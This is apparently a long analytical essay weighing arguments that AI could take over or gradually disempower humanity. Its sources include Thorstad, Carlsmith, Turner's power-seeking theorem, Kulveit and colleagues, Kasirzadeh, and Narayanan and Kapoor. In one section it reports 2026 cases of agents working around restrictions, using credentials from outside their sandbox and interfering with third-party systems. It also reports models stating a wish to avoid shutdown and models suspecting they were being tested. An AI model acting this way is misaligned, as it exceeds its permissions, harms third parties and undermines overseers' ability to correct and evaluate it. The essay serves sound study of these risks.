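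The step from pursuing power to seeking domination is even harder to justify. Thorstad gives the example of hoping to be paid every month, which is pursuing a little power. Far fewer people would rob a bank, and hardly anybody seeks total and permanent control over humanity, partly because most people find it unappealing. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make the same point about countries, which compete for power without obliterating all their rivals and may care at least modestly about the people who live in them.

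Defenders usually answer that a misaligned AI system would not have such scruples. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that was slightly too keen on people drinking green tea would be misaligned but no cause for worry. The argument requires a much more misaligned system, such as one that barely minds disempowering people, or one that values its goal so highly that no harm to them could outweigh it.

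Russell's best-known illustration is a machine told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, which gives everyone tumours to test its drugs. Real examples are smaller in scale. Designers rewarded one agent for having few visibly dry tomato plants, and it put a bucket over its head so that it could not see them. Another agent, trained to open chests with keys, learned to collect keys as an end in itself and left the chests shut. Thorstad thinks these are failures of very simple systems. When he asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research, it refused and gave the right moral reasons. He expects such mistakes to become rarer as AI systems learn from wider experience.

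The other support for the strongest claim is a 2021 proof by Alexander Turner and colleagues that, in a certain kind of model, an agent usually does better by keeping its options open. A much simplified version shows how the proof works. An agent can shut down permanently, or it can enter a room and settle in whichever of two places it prefers. The values 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. Shutting down is best in the two arrangements where it has the value 3, and entering the room is best in the other four. If all six arrangements were equally likely, the agent would avoid shutdown two times out of three. With more places in the room, it would avoid shutdown even more often.

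Thorstad replies by replacing the single shutdown state with what he calls Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland has ten states and there are still two places in the room, the best of the twelve outcomes lies in Dreamland in ten out of every twelve arrangements. By the same reasoning, most agents would now choose to count sheep forever, and anyone worried about AI could relax. If that conclusion is absurd because a sensible agent would regard all ten states as much the same, then counting arrangements is also a poor way to predict what the agent would do about shutdown.

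Thorstad also doubts that an agent could easily have had the opposite values. He values helping an old lady across the street above robbing her, and a possible person with those two values swapped would prefer robbery. It doesn't follow that Thorstad was lucky to avoid being that person, since neither upbringing nor training is a random draw. The theorem also doesn't specify what an agent wants power for. Turner and colleagues define power as being well placed to achieve one's goals, which would be useful to an agent that wanted to save the whales.

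Gallow grants more for the sake of argument and still finds the conclusion weak. He supposes that a superintelligent agent has desires drawn at random and asks which choices would then be more likely than chance. He finds biases towards leaving less to chance, keeping one's present desires, and making choices that allow more choices later, but no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the bias towards keeping one's desires, arguing that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, adds that arguments of this kind need an account of what it is to promote a goal.

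The objection succeeds against the claim that takeover follows from intelligence plus almost any goal. Applied to Dreamland, arguments about "most possible minds" seem to give an answer that nobody believes, as the gorilla comparison did when applied to mice. The objection is less damaging to Carlsmith, who calls instrumental convergence an empirical claim and allows that training might produce agents that never consider plans for seizing power, much as most people never consider murder.

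### Replies, and the evidence from 2026

Carlsmith had already answered the objection that most people don't seek power. He wrote that few people devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. People hold back partly because they are about as capable as the people around them, and because laws and other people constrain them. A much more capable agent might be able to gain a great deal of power with little effort.

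Gallow warns against assuming that seeking power would have fewer drawbacks for a more capable agent, because a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, and nobody knows what it wants. He is right, but the risk of failure depends on ability, and a more capable agent will fail less often. The cheque example is therefore a good reason to expect AI to pursue power more as it improves. It gives little support to the strongest claim, because picking up a cheque hurts nobody. Someone who would cross the street for a cheque might still refuse to rob a bank, so the strongest claim again depends on whether the agent has scruples.

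A better reply is that a system can know what people object to without caring about it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that a machine clever enough to subvert human society would have to understand the trouble it was causing. Russell answered that the machine might understand this and carry on, because its objective gave that trouble no weight. GPT-4o's answer about tumours shows that it knew what a decent reply would be, but the answer is weaker evidence of what an agent would do halfway through a long task, with real tools and an obstacle in its way.

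Some evidence also goes against Thorstad's expectation that these mistakes fade with capability. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) describes a study in which researchers gave AI agents slightly wrong goals. The more capable agents strayed further from what the researchers had intended, sometimes very suddenly. In another study, larger language models were more likely to say that they wanted power and wanted to avoid shutdown. Hadshar treats both findings as tentative signs.

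Defenders can also reply that Thorstad asks them to prove more than they need to. His strongest claim is about a wide range of agents, while Carlsmith's fourth premise is only about some. If companies use thousands of different agents, most could be scrupulous and a few might still be dangerous. But those few would have to overcome everyone else, including the other AI systems, so this reply works only if the dangerous agents are far more capable than the rest or if many of them share the same fault.

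When Hadshar reviewed the evidence in 2023, there was no public example of an AI system seeking power because of misaligned goals. The evidence is less reassuring now. In 2026, AI developers and government testers reported agents that worked around restrictions when they should have stopped, used credentials and files from outside the environment meant to contain them, and interfered with real computer systems belonging to third parties. In some cases, a model did things that it often called harmful when asked about them separately. Newer models have done this less in some tests, but they also suspect more often that they are being tested, so it is hard to tell how much they have improved.

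These cases count against relying on what a model says it would do, and give some support to the claim that agents will take access nobody gave them when it helps with a task. They don't come close to supporting the strongest claim, because none shows an agent that would accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity to achieve its goal. Most are near petty theft on Thorstad's scale, which runs from drawing a salary to ruling the world.

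The lack of such a case is only modestly reassuring, because some of the researchers Hadshar interviewed would not expect to see one until AI systems were more capable and pursued goals more consistently. An agent with such an aim would also have good reason to hide it. These are reasons the evidence would be hard to find, but they don't make the claim more likely.

The reported cases also mostly involve agents trying to finish a job they were given. Such an agent may break a rule to get the job done, but it has no further use for power afterward. Permanent control over people would be useful to an agent with a vast goal that had no end date, so the argument again depends on agents having such goals, which is the premise Ngo trusted least.

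## The argument that human influence erodes without a takeover

The AI takeover argument depends on agents that would take power from people. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that humanity could permanently lose its influence without such agents, because machines would become better than people at almost every job in society. They think this could happen even if every AI system did what its designers intended.

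### Why institutions have served people

Kulveit and colleagues start by arguing that economies, states and cultures now serve people tolerably well because none of them can run without people. A company needs workers and customers, a government needs taxpayers and soldiers, and an idea needs somebody to believe it and pass it on. This dependence gives people explicit influence, as when they vote or choose what to buy, and implicit influence, which is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. For example, under any constitution, a government that let its whole population starve would lose its harvest and its army.

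David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2025 that even the North Korean government has to feed its farmers and soldiers. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said, and he expects AI to end that need.

If he is right, the argument doesn't need step 3, since AI would only have to be a better employee than a person. People would lose their implicit influence as machines replaced them. Kulveit and colleagues think their explicit influence would weaken too, because a vote or a boycott counts for less when nobody depends on the people behind it.

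Duvenaud supports the premise with a historical example from the political scientist Allan Dafoe. In Dafoe's account, Prussia began to educate its subjects in the 1700s because large armies with muskets, which needed educated soldiers, had become more effective than older kinds of army. The elites disliked making the population more powerful, but competition with other states forced them to accept it. If ordinary people got schooling, and later a say in government, because states needed them, they could lose both once states no longer do.

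This is only one explanation of democracy. Rich democracies also look after many people whose work they don't need, such as pensioners and people with severe disabilities. A defender of the argument can answer that these people have working relatives and fellow voters whom the state does need. Nobody knows how a democracy would treat its citizens if it needed none of them.

*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* (2026), a forum essay, questions how well institutions serve people even now. It objects that the framework assumes today's institutions are responsive enough to correct their mistakes, so any conclusion that depends on this assumption would be affected if it were wrong. Duvenaud thinks people already have rather little control over their governments. If he is right, becoming unnecessary is a more alarming prospect, because people would have less control to protect them, but they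 may also never have had some of the influence they stand to lose.

### Work, money and soldiers

In the economy, the process begins with wages. Economists often point out that the amount of work isn't fixed, and that even someone who is worse than a machine at everything can in principle sell something at some price. Duvenaud accepts this but thinks people won't find work that way in practice, because employing them is a nuisance. Companies wouldn't hire 12-year-olds even for a dollar an hour, and the law forbids it anyway. He expects adults to compare with capable machines in much the same way, and that it will eventually seem irresponsible to put a human surgeon in charge of an operation. A company that kept its staff out of kindness would lose business to one that replaced them with machines.

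People also steer the economy by spending, and as wages disappeared, their share of total spending would shrink. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish this from becoming poor. People might be able to buy more than ever and still have less and less influence over what the economy produces, because most of its activity would consist of machines supplying other machines.

In *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* (2025), the researcher Tom Davidson objects that if AI systems earn no wages, all income will go to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50% and give the money to people. He expects a small number of people to become enormously rich, which is different from everyone losing economic power.

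Duvenaud replies that the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet most of the new wealth went to others. This shows that an owning class can miss a boom, but the people who got rich instead were also human, so the example supports Davidson's forecast at least as well as Duvenaud's. For human ownership to end, AI systems would have to acquire property of their own, or manage people's property so independently that the owners' wishes no longer mattered. Duvenaud thinks the law might eventually recognise AI systems as persons, but he admits that this part of the story is vague.

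States depend on people for soldiers as well as money. Someone who wants to stage a coup today has to persuade many soldiers to take part, and they may refuse. Duvenaud says that with an army of robots, power would belong to whoever had administrator access. Protest would also lose force. He recalls the Canadian lorry drivers who opposed a vaccine rule during the pandemic by parking in the capital and sounding their horns for weeks. Nobody could do that in a country with driverless lorries.

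He also expects governments to have more reason to suppress protest. People without jobs would have plenty of time to campaign, and if they lived on state payments, campaigning would be their main way to increase their income. A government facing permanent unrest might restrict protest and, unlike today's governments, would not need people to be free to move about and go to work.

### Culture without human carriers

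Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as something that evolves. People invent stories, habits, beliefs and rules and copy some more than others, so some become common and others die out. Whether an idea spreads depends only loosely on whether it is good for anyone. But the need for living people to carry an idea has always limited how harmful a successful one could be. Duvenaud's example is the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that, as he describes it, believed in no violence and no sex, beliefs that leave a group with few children and no defence.

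The first way AI weakens this limit is by producing culture itself. Suppose a publisher uses AI to write a thousand bedtime stories a night, keeps the ten that hold children's attention longest, and bases the next night's stories on those. Within a few months the stories would be very good at keeping children awake, which nobody wanted, even though the AI did what the publisher asked. Harari also expects AI to produce much of human culture, but this mechanism explains why the results might suit people badly. Something similar already happens with online videos. Duvenaud says that viewers regret the time they spend on clickbait and its makers know it is poor, but those who make something better get fewer views. Giving every maker an obedient AI would not change which videos get more views.

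AI is also becoming an intermediary. More and more people get their news from AI summaries, read foreign writers in AI translation, and ask a chatbot what to think about a dispute. Duvenaud says that people who wanted to set the accepted view of a controversial subject used to fight over its Wikipedia article, but would now do better to influence how ChatGPT presents it. An AI companion can pass on habits and opinions as a friend does, but a company chooses how the companion behaves and may profit from prolonging the friendship.

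The biggest change to culture comes when AI becomes its audience. Until recently, everything people wrote eventually needed a human reader. If AI agents do the shopping, shops will write their descriptions to appeal to them, and if AI agents screen job applications, applicants will do the same. Ideas could then spread among machines and affect what the machines do without appealing to any person. A group of people who adopted a creed that called for humanity to step aside would harm themselves and probably not last long, but software that repeated the creed to other software would not be harmed by doing so. Davidson, who rejects much of the paper, agrees that this constraint on culture would no longer apply.

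Duvenaud sees an early sign of such forces in the summer of 2025, when OpenAI replaced its model GPT-4o with GPT-5, then brought the old model back because so many users had become attached to it. Nobody had planned this attachment, and it led people to demand that a company spend its computing power on keeping a particular AI system running. He concedes that this isn't an example of disempowerment, since the users got what they wanted. It could even count against the argument, because ordinary customers made a powerful company change its mind.

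*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, connects changes in individuals with changes in society. It describes a case in which people working with AI produce work that expresses different values than they would have expressed on their own. If they are also more efficient, they will outcompete people who work without AI, and more of the important work in culture and the economy will reflect values that nobody chose.

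Davidson replies that people would still be the paying audience, so making things they like will be profitable as long as they have most of the money. Davidson also argues that people whom AI exploits will visibly do badly, while others will do well by choosing what helps them flourish, and that the next generation will copy those who do well. Duvenaud agrees that culture for humans might survive, but only as a small niche in a much larger machine economy that could easily destroy it.

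The history of smoking gives some support to both of them. Once doctors had shown that cigarettes caused lung cancer, smoking became less common and less admired in many rich countries, much as Davidson would predict. But this took decades, and it happened because governments taxed cigarettes, restricted advertising and banned smoking indoors, not because people copied their healthier neighbours. The correction in culture therefore depended on a state that was still willing to act.

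### From lost jobs to lost influence

Kulveit and colleagues think this kind of rescue would become less likely because losing influence in one system makes it harder to use the others. Here is how that might work in an imaginary country with invented figures.

Suppose a government collects $100 billion a year, $70 billion from taxes on wages and $30 billion from taxes on company profits. AI then replaces half of all paid work. Wage taxes fall to $35 billion, but profits rise sharply and the taxes on them reach $90 billion. The government now has $125 billion to spend, so it seems stronger than before, but the share of its money that comes from people's wages has fallen from 70% to 28%.

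Before the change, a general strike would have cut off most of the government's income, because striking workers earn no wages and idle factories make no profits. Now most of that income would continue during a strike. A few AI companies pay for a large part of the budget, and they can threaten to move abroad. If ministers must choose between retraining workers and building the power stations that the companies want for their data centres, the power stations will seem more urgent. The companies can also use their profits to campaign for automation, and many voters will learn about the issue from the companies' own chatbots. With less retraining and weaker opposition, businesses replace more workers, wage taxes fall again, and people who want to stop the process are in a weaker position than before.

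The weakest step in this scenario is the one between money and representation. Elections still take place in it, so ministers who neglected retraining could lose the next one.

States that live on oil give some idea of what happens when governments don't need their citizens' taxes. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses them as evidence and proposes that governments introduce a new tax on AI before they lose the incentive to help their citizens. It names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and says that most people in such states live in abject poverty. That isn't true of Saudi Arabia or Oman, whose governments have spent a great deal of oil money on their citizens while giving them little political power. So these two countries are better evidence that citizens can lack influence and still live comfortably.

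Duvenaud contrasts Saudi Arabia with Norway, where a strong democratic government has shared out the oil wealth. Norway shows that a state can still answer to its people when it has a large income that doesn't come from their work. But oil income replaces only taxes. Norway still needs its nurses, teachers and soldiers, and AI might replace them too.

### A perfect storm

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes a more violent way for gradual changes to end in catastrophe. Her paper *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) calls a risk decisive if one abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent system turning everything into paperclips, could cause human extinction or ruin humanity's prospects beyond recovery. She calls a risk accumulative if many smaller disruptions could weaken society over time until a further shock caused a collapse from which it could not recover. Climate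 change works like this, since no single emission does much harm.

Her main example is a "perfect storm" in 2040. By then, fake and manipulative content has made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into homes through internet-connected fridges and mirrors, and governments watch everyone. AI has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% own more than 70% of the world's wealth. Governments have considered paying everyone a basic income, but companies resist the necessary taxes. The world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc.

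None of this is yet a catastrophe. Then an AI-driven cyberattack knocks out power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, and riots break out. Governments can't restore order because people no longer know what to believe or whom to trust, and they can't organise a joint response because each is busy with its own country's crisis. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. A society that hadn't lost its ability to recover might have survived the same cyberattack.

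Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group both reject the idea that the danger must arrive all at once, but they predict nearly opposite endings. In Kasirzadeh's perfect storm, the systems that people depend on stop working, while in the gradual disempowerment predicted by Kulveit's group, those systems work extremely well and no longer depend on people. The first ending might even reverse the second, because if the power grids failed for good, the data centres would stop, and whoever was left in charge would need farmers, mechanics and soldiers again.

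### What would make the loss permanent

People have often lost influence and won it back, so losing influence is not enough for an existential catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that disempowerment is permanent only if people have no realistic way to regain their influence, and that heavy dependence on AI does not prove they have none.

Kasirzadeh argues for permanence in her reply to the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She says the modern world is far more interconnected than any earlier civilisation, so a collapse in one region can quickly become global, as the COVID-19 pandemic did. This is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread, but a weaker reason to expect it to last. After the pandemic, the world economy was growing again by 2021. At most, interconnection means that a global collapse would leave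 no healthy neighbours to help with rebuilding, whereas past collapses usually did. That would slow recovery, but it doesn't show that recovery would never come.

Kulveit and colleagues have a better argument that the loss is global and permanent. They say it is global because those who resist replacing people will eventually give way to those who don't, wherever they are. It is permanent, they say, because the process destroys the means that people would use to reverse it. When people have won influence from those in power, they have often used strikes, tax revolts and mutinies, which work only against somebody who needs workers, taxpayers or soldiers. Once machines do the work and the fighting, these threats lose their force, and people's bargaining power keeps shrinking as long as that lasts.

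*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), by Subramanyam Sahoo, adds the loss of skill to the argument. Institutions delegate more decisions to AI because they come to see human judgement as slow and expensive. People then lose the ability to make those decisions and eventually can't challenge them, even though they keep the vote and their official titles. Lost skill would make a reversal harder, but people can relearn skills, and institutions can change course as Klarna did, at least while there are still experienced people to hire.

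Both arguments explain why ordinary people would struggle to regain influence, but not why nobody could. In Davidson's view, a few dozen people would still be in charge: the presidents of the leading countries and the heads of the big AI companies. If their AI systems were truthful and did what they wanted, the systems would warn the leaders that they were about to lose power. With so few people involved and so much to lose, it is hard to see why they would not agree to stop. He therefore expects extreme concentration of power among humans. That could still be an existential catastrophe, much like the permanent oppressive regime in Greaves's example, but not every human would have lost control.

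Davidson then tried to build a more convincing version. In it, about 20 companies and several rival blocs develop AI that doesn't seek power but also doesn't quite share people's goals. Anyone who wants to compete has to use it, even though its users get only a small share of the value it creates. People adopt beliefs that make them feel better about this, such as that AI systems deserve the resources. They choose AI that flatters them over AI that warns them, and companies stop selling AI that gives warnings. Those who see what is happening can't persuade the rest, who take every warning as an insult. Davidson found this scenario more persuasive than he had expected, though still unlikely. It depends on AI being somewhat misaligned.

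Duvenaud himself thinks the most likely course is that people gradually lose their connection to the army and the state, and then somebody, human or AI, quickly seizes power. On that view, gradual disempowerment matters mostly because it would leave nobody able to resist.

### Conflict and resistance

The philosopher Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticizes both scenarios for leaving out people's reactions. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he argues that the feedback in the scenarios always makes matters worse. In them, job losses weaken workers, which leads to more job losses, but never to a successful movement to limit AI. He thinks both papers treat technology as if it developed by its own logic while people did nothing to change its course.

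Jedlička cites many past examples of people resisting new technology. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike over AI in 2023. Jedlička points out that AI threatens skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the workers threatened by earlier machines. He imagines a society that splits into "AI-loyalists", whose incomes depend on the industry, and radicals who want to stop it. He also expects countries to respond differently. The European Union has strict AI laws and a tradition of protecting workers, and the Chinese Communist Party can tightly control how companies use AI, so he thinks a single worldwide slide into powerlessness is unlikely.

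He even thinks the fear of losing control might prevent the loss. People could react so strongly to the prospect of superhuman AI that they change its development before it arrives, which he calls a "social singularity". *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of AI and work in 33 parliaments, argues that political conflict over a technology can begin before it has displaced anybody. Parties can offer compensation or retraining after workers are displaced, but they can also set conditions on the use of AI or try to slow its adoption.

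Jedlička's criticism goes too far as a description of Kasirzadeh's paper. Her perfect storm scenario includes riots, wars and rival blocs, she allows for temporary recoveries, and she mentions feedback that contains a crisis until it passes a threshold. She also describes citizens who resist surveillance and governments that respond with more of it, but no resistance in her scenario succeeds. The criticism fits Kulveit and colleagues better, since they say little about open conflict and expect automated security forces to be able to contain a revolt. But they do ask whether people would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it.

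They answer that competition may put those who resist at a disadvantage. Suppose two countries start with economies of equal size. One protects human jobs and grows by 2% a year, while the other automates everything it can and grows by 5%. After 25 years, the second economy is about twice as large as the first and can buy a much larger army. The first country's voters may then decide that protecting jobs puts their country at too much risk. Duvenaud expects politicians to promise repeatedly that AI will not take people's jobs, and then to find no workable way to keep the promise. He also says it doesn't help much if everyone can see what is coming, since many people saw the First World War coming and their efforts to prevent it added to the danger. If this reply is right, Jedlička's point about divergence counts against him, because differences between countries allow the less scrupulous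 ones to win.

This reply doesn't show that competition would remove the countries that resist, though. A country that grows more slowly than its rival becomes relatively poorer, but it doesn't usually disappear or lose control of its own courts and schools. The faster-growing countries would have to conquer the resisters or make them so dependent that they had to copy the faster-growing countries' policies. Differences between countries can also protect humanity as a whole. Chin and colleagues observe that humanity has been resilient because its many parts tend to fail in different ways. Countries that kept people in important roles would give the others a working example to return to.

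Jedlička also concedes that the Luddites' direct impact was mostly short-lived, that a failed revolt may strengthen the system it attacks, and that the drift Kulveit and colleagues predict could continue for a long time before anything interrupted it. His mechanisms make a smooth loss of human influence less likely, but resistance could still fail.

That depends partly on how fierce the competition is, which researchers have begun to model. Duvenaud describes work by MacInnes and colleagues on how rivalry between states limits what they can spend on their citizens' welfare. Other researchers responded with a model in which there are only two powers and both can keep spending heavily on welfare without falling behind. The United States and China are well ahead of everyone else in AI, so the second model may be closer to reality, though neither country could count on the other to maintain the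 balance it describes.

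## The case that disruption is not catastrophe

Many critics of the argument expect AI to cause cultural disruption, meaning a large change in a society's beliefs, institutions, work or self-understanding that people live through, as they lived through industrialisation. They deny that this disruption must end in lasting powerlessness or extinction. They give different reasons, which apply to different steps of the argument.

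### Capability is not power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute step 3, the principle that whoever is best at a capability comes to control what it sustains. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed economies without anyone having to treat them as a rival species. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment, and argue that humans owe theirs to technology. People today have much the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors, but better knowledge and tools let them change the planet's climate.

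"AI as Normal Technology" treats AI as a tool that extends human abilities, and so compares AI working alone with people working with AI. It argues that AI alone will seldom be far ahead. A human partner can add almost nothing to a chess program, but the paper argues that few real tasks reward fast calculation as chess does. Where a task does need superhuman speed, as in running a nuclear reactor, engineers build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part and people keep control of the whole system.

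Narayanan and Kapoor divide the feared process into two stages: first, greater capability gives AI more power, and then that power leads to a loss of control. People who fear superintelligence tend to assume that nobody can prevent the first stage, so they try to align powerful AI with human goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent the first stage by letting AI become more capable while limiting what it is allowed to do. For example, a company might let an AI agent pay bills from one account with a spending limit. Software could freeze the account if the payments looked odd, staff could reverse any transfer within a day, and auditors could check the records each month. Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to approve every payment, because that person would soon approve them without looking, or the company would lose business to a rival that skipped the check.

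They also expect institutions to take decades to adopt AI. After Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, it took nearly 40 years for electricity to show up in productivity figures. Factory owners gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until they rearranged their factories around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers.

Adoption may be even slower where mistakes are dangerous. The health software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis, so in the tests it was partly predicting what doctors already knew.

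Some of the essay's evidence on adoption is old, including a finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan gave newer evidence in a keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). His team tested models that three leading companies released over about two years, and found that accuracy rose steeply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent that does 70% of tasks correctly is very useful if it is always the same 70%, but if it might fail at any task, somebody has to check everything it does.

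### The prediction about persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and especially if they have simple automated tools. They make the same prediction for "persuading people to act against their own self-interest", which bears directly on Harari's argument from language.

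Because the prediction refers to self-interest, experiments on AI persuasion test it only if the people persuaded stand to lose something that matters to them. People lose nothing when a chatbot changes their opinion about a tax. They lose a little when it talks them into giving a £20 bonus to charity, but people often give to charity anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that they haven't settled how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as impatience.

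Even if the prediction is correct, it rules out only one of Harari's routes to a loss of control. An overworked judge who signs whatever AI drafts, or a saver who lets AI choose investments, isn't obviously acting against self-interest and may be better off for years.

In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the writer Scott Alexander disputes much of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. He argues that humans evolved on the savanna, where nothing rewarded them for making the best possible forecasts, so there is no reason to think they are close to the limit of forecasting ability. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that human performance depends on training and tools rather than biology, and that better AI will improve the people who use it. This is a good answer as long as people add something to what the AI can do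 alone, as chess players once did but no longer do.

### How far the objection goes

If humans owe their power to technology, an AI system that is better at inventing and using technology could gain power in the same way. Carlsmith makes this point about organisation too, since AI agents could also form groups. He thinks their skill with technology is one of the main things that would make them formidable.

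Slow adoption is a better objection to a sudden AI takeover than to gradual disempowerment, which could easily take several decades. Against the gradual version, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on their forecast that more and more human work will consist of telling AI what to do and checking that it has done it. Narayanan compares such workers to crane operators, who control the lifting without doing it themselves. The forecast depends on market forces, because they expect poorly controlled AI to make too many errors to be worth using. If AI came to make fewer errors than the people supervising it, companies would lose that reason for keeping them.

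In the 2026 keynote, Narayanan said that a future in which AI owns companies and hires and fires people would be catastrophic for human dignity and democratic government, even if the AI were aligned. Kulveit and colleagues have a similar view of where such a process would lead. Unlike them, Narayanan thinks people can refuse to start it, though he said this would take policy, politics and a lot of hard work.

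Slow adoption also gives little protection against criminals and terrorists. The journalist Derek Thompson accepted the essay's account of the labour market but not of the dangers, and Narayanan and Kapoor replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They concede that attackers can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. Their answer is resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. After the first internet worms caused billions of dollars of damage, software companies improved browsers and operating systems, fixed faults faster and paid people to report new ones, and governments didn't ration computers. But Narayanan and Kapoor warn that many schools, hospitals and power grids are still poorly defended. Their original essay also leaves out military AI, which is a serious gap, given Duvenaud's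 point about armies of robots.

Thorstad objected that a capable agent need not want total power, whereas this objection is that wanting it would not be enough to get it. It shows that step 3 need not hold, and gives reasons to expect it to fail for some time, but it doesn't show that the final conclusion is false, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that it does. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could help settle the matter. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 seemed to have about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until astronomers took more measurements. They also offer no view of what will happen after the next few decades, and they accept in the guide that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly build better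 AI systems.

### Who is taking control?

Emily Bender replies to Harari that talk of AI taking over language, law or religion hides the people and companies who build and deploy the systems.

Suppose a justice ministry buys a program that recommends prison sentences, and the ministry tells judges to follow it unless they can give written reasons not to. A newspaper might report that AI had taken over sentencing. That report would make the change look harder to resist than it is, because it leaves out the minister who signed the contract, the company that sold the program and the judges who went along with it. Voters can remove a minister, and a court can fine a company, but nobody can do either to "AI". The company might even prefer this report, because readers would be arguing about a superior new kind of mind instead of a government contract.

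Bender's objection applies to step 3, and to the way steps 2 to 4 present AI as the one acting. AI might be better than anyone at drafting laws while its owners held the control, which would be the kind of concentration of power that Davidson expects. The economist Pierre Lemieux raised a similar worry in a 2023 Econlib reply to Harari's Economist essay. He feared domination "by robots or by the tyrants who would use them", and thought that Harari's proposal for a government agency to approve new AI would help the tyrants. Bender focuses on companies and Lemieux on governments, but both are concerned with which people will hold power over others.

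In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) assess a related argument, which they call the argument from human frailty. The argument is that AI can threaten humanity's existence only if people are careless, greedy, foolish or malicious. On this view, reducing those failings would reduce the risk, and since there are plenty of other reasons to reduce them, there is little need to spend much on studying AI takeovers.

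Swoboda and colleagues reply that the first claim may not be true in every case. Several groups of researchers might each publish something harmless that is dangerous only in combination with the others' results. A defender could say that failing to coordinate is a human failing too, but then every accident with any technology comes from human failings, and the claim doesn't help anyone prevent the next one. To make it helpful, somebody would have to work out which failings could lead to an AI takeover, which means studying takeovers. Swoboda and colleagues also doubt that people can overcome their failings well enough. They point out that Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, both leading AI researchers, disagree so widely about the danger that at least one of them must be fundamentally wrong.

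Being responsible for an AI agent is also different from being able to control it. A company could be entirely to blame for releasing an agent that it could no longer stop. Bender's objection is right about who is making the decisions now, and it undermines any suggestion that the outcome is inevitable, a suggestion Harari himself now rejects. Step 4 is unproved rather than false, because the objection doesn't settle whether those people will still be able to reverse their decisions.

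### Diminished but alive

The philosopher Nir Eisikovits, of the University of Massachusetts Boston, agrees that AI is an existential threat, but in a different sense. In *AI Is an Existential Threat* (Scientific American, 2023), he argues that AI can change how people see themselves and erode abilities and experiences they consider essential to being human.

His main example is judgement. People are handing algorithms more and more decisions, such as whom to hire, who should get a loan and what to watch, and he argues that they are likely to get worse at making these decisions as they make fewer of them. He also values chance. People who wander into a concert and love the music are later glad it happened, but recommendation systems are designed to leave less to chance. His last example is education, where ChatGPT could end the written assignments that teach students how to think. "The human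 species will survive such losses," he writes, but he thinks human life will be poorer.

Most of this case is aimed at step 6, extinction. Eisikovits also uses "existential" differently from Bostrom and Ord. Swoboda and colleagues complain that both sides of the debate use "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential" interchangeably. They would reserve "existential risk" mainly for the risk of extinction, since most people in the debate are discussing that. Under their definition, what Eisikovits fears is not an existential risk.

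Eisikovits's reasons for dismissing extinction are weaker now than when he wrote. He said that AI could carry out specific tasks but couldn't plan the steps towards a broad goal, and that it lacked autonomous access to enough critical infrastructure to do great damage. AI agents now plan and carry out long tasks, and some have interfered with real computer systems without permission. This doesn't make extinction likely, but he showed only that the AI of 2023 could not cause it.

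A defender of the six steps can also reply with Sahoo's point that people who lose a skill may lose control along with it. A loan officer who has not assessed an application in ten years will struggle to notice when the algorithm starts rejecting the wrong applicants. Narayanan warns of a similar "dependence spiral", in which people use AI for tasks they haven't mastered and lose whatever skill they had.

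Only some losses of human capabilities would reduce people's control. Voters would have less control over their government if they could no longer tell whether its budget added up. If they stopped discovering music by accident, they would lose something they loved but have as much control as before.

A cultural loss can be severe and permanent without bringing anyone closer to extinction. Suppose a people's language dies out as the last children who might have learned it grow up speaking the language of the nearest city, which gets them into better schools and jobs. Their grandchildren live longer than anyone in the family before them, but they can't understand the old songs or most of the jokes, and recordings can't bring back a village where everyone spoke the language. Nobody dies as a result, but many of the grandchildren would rightly regard it as a terrible loss.

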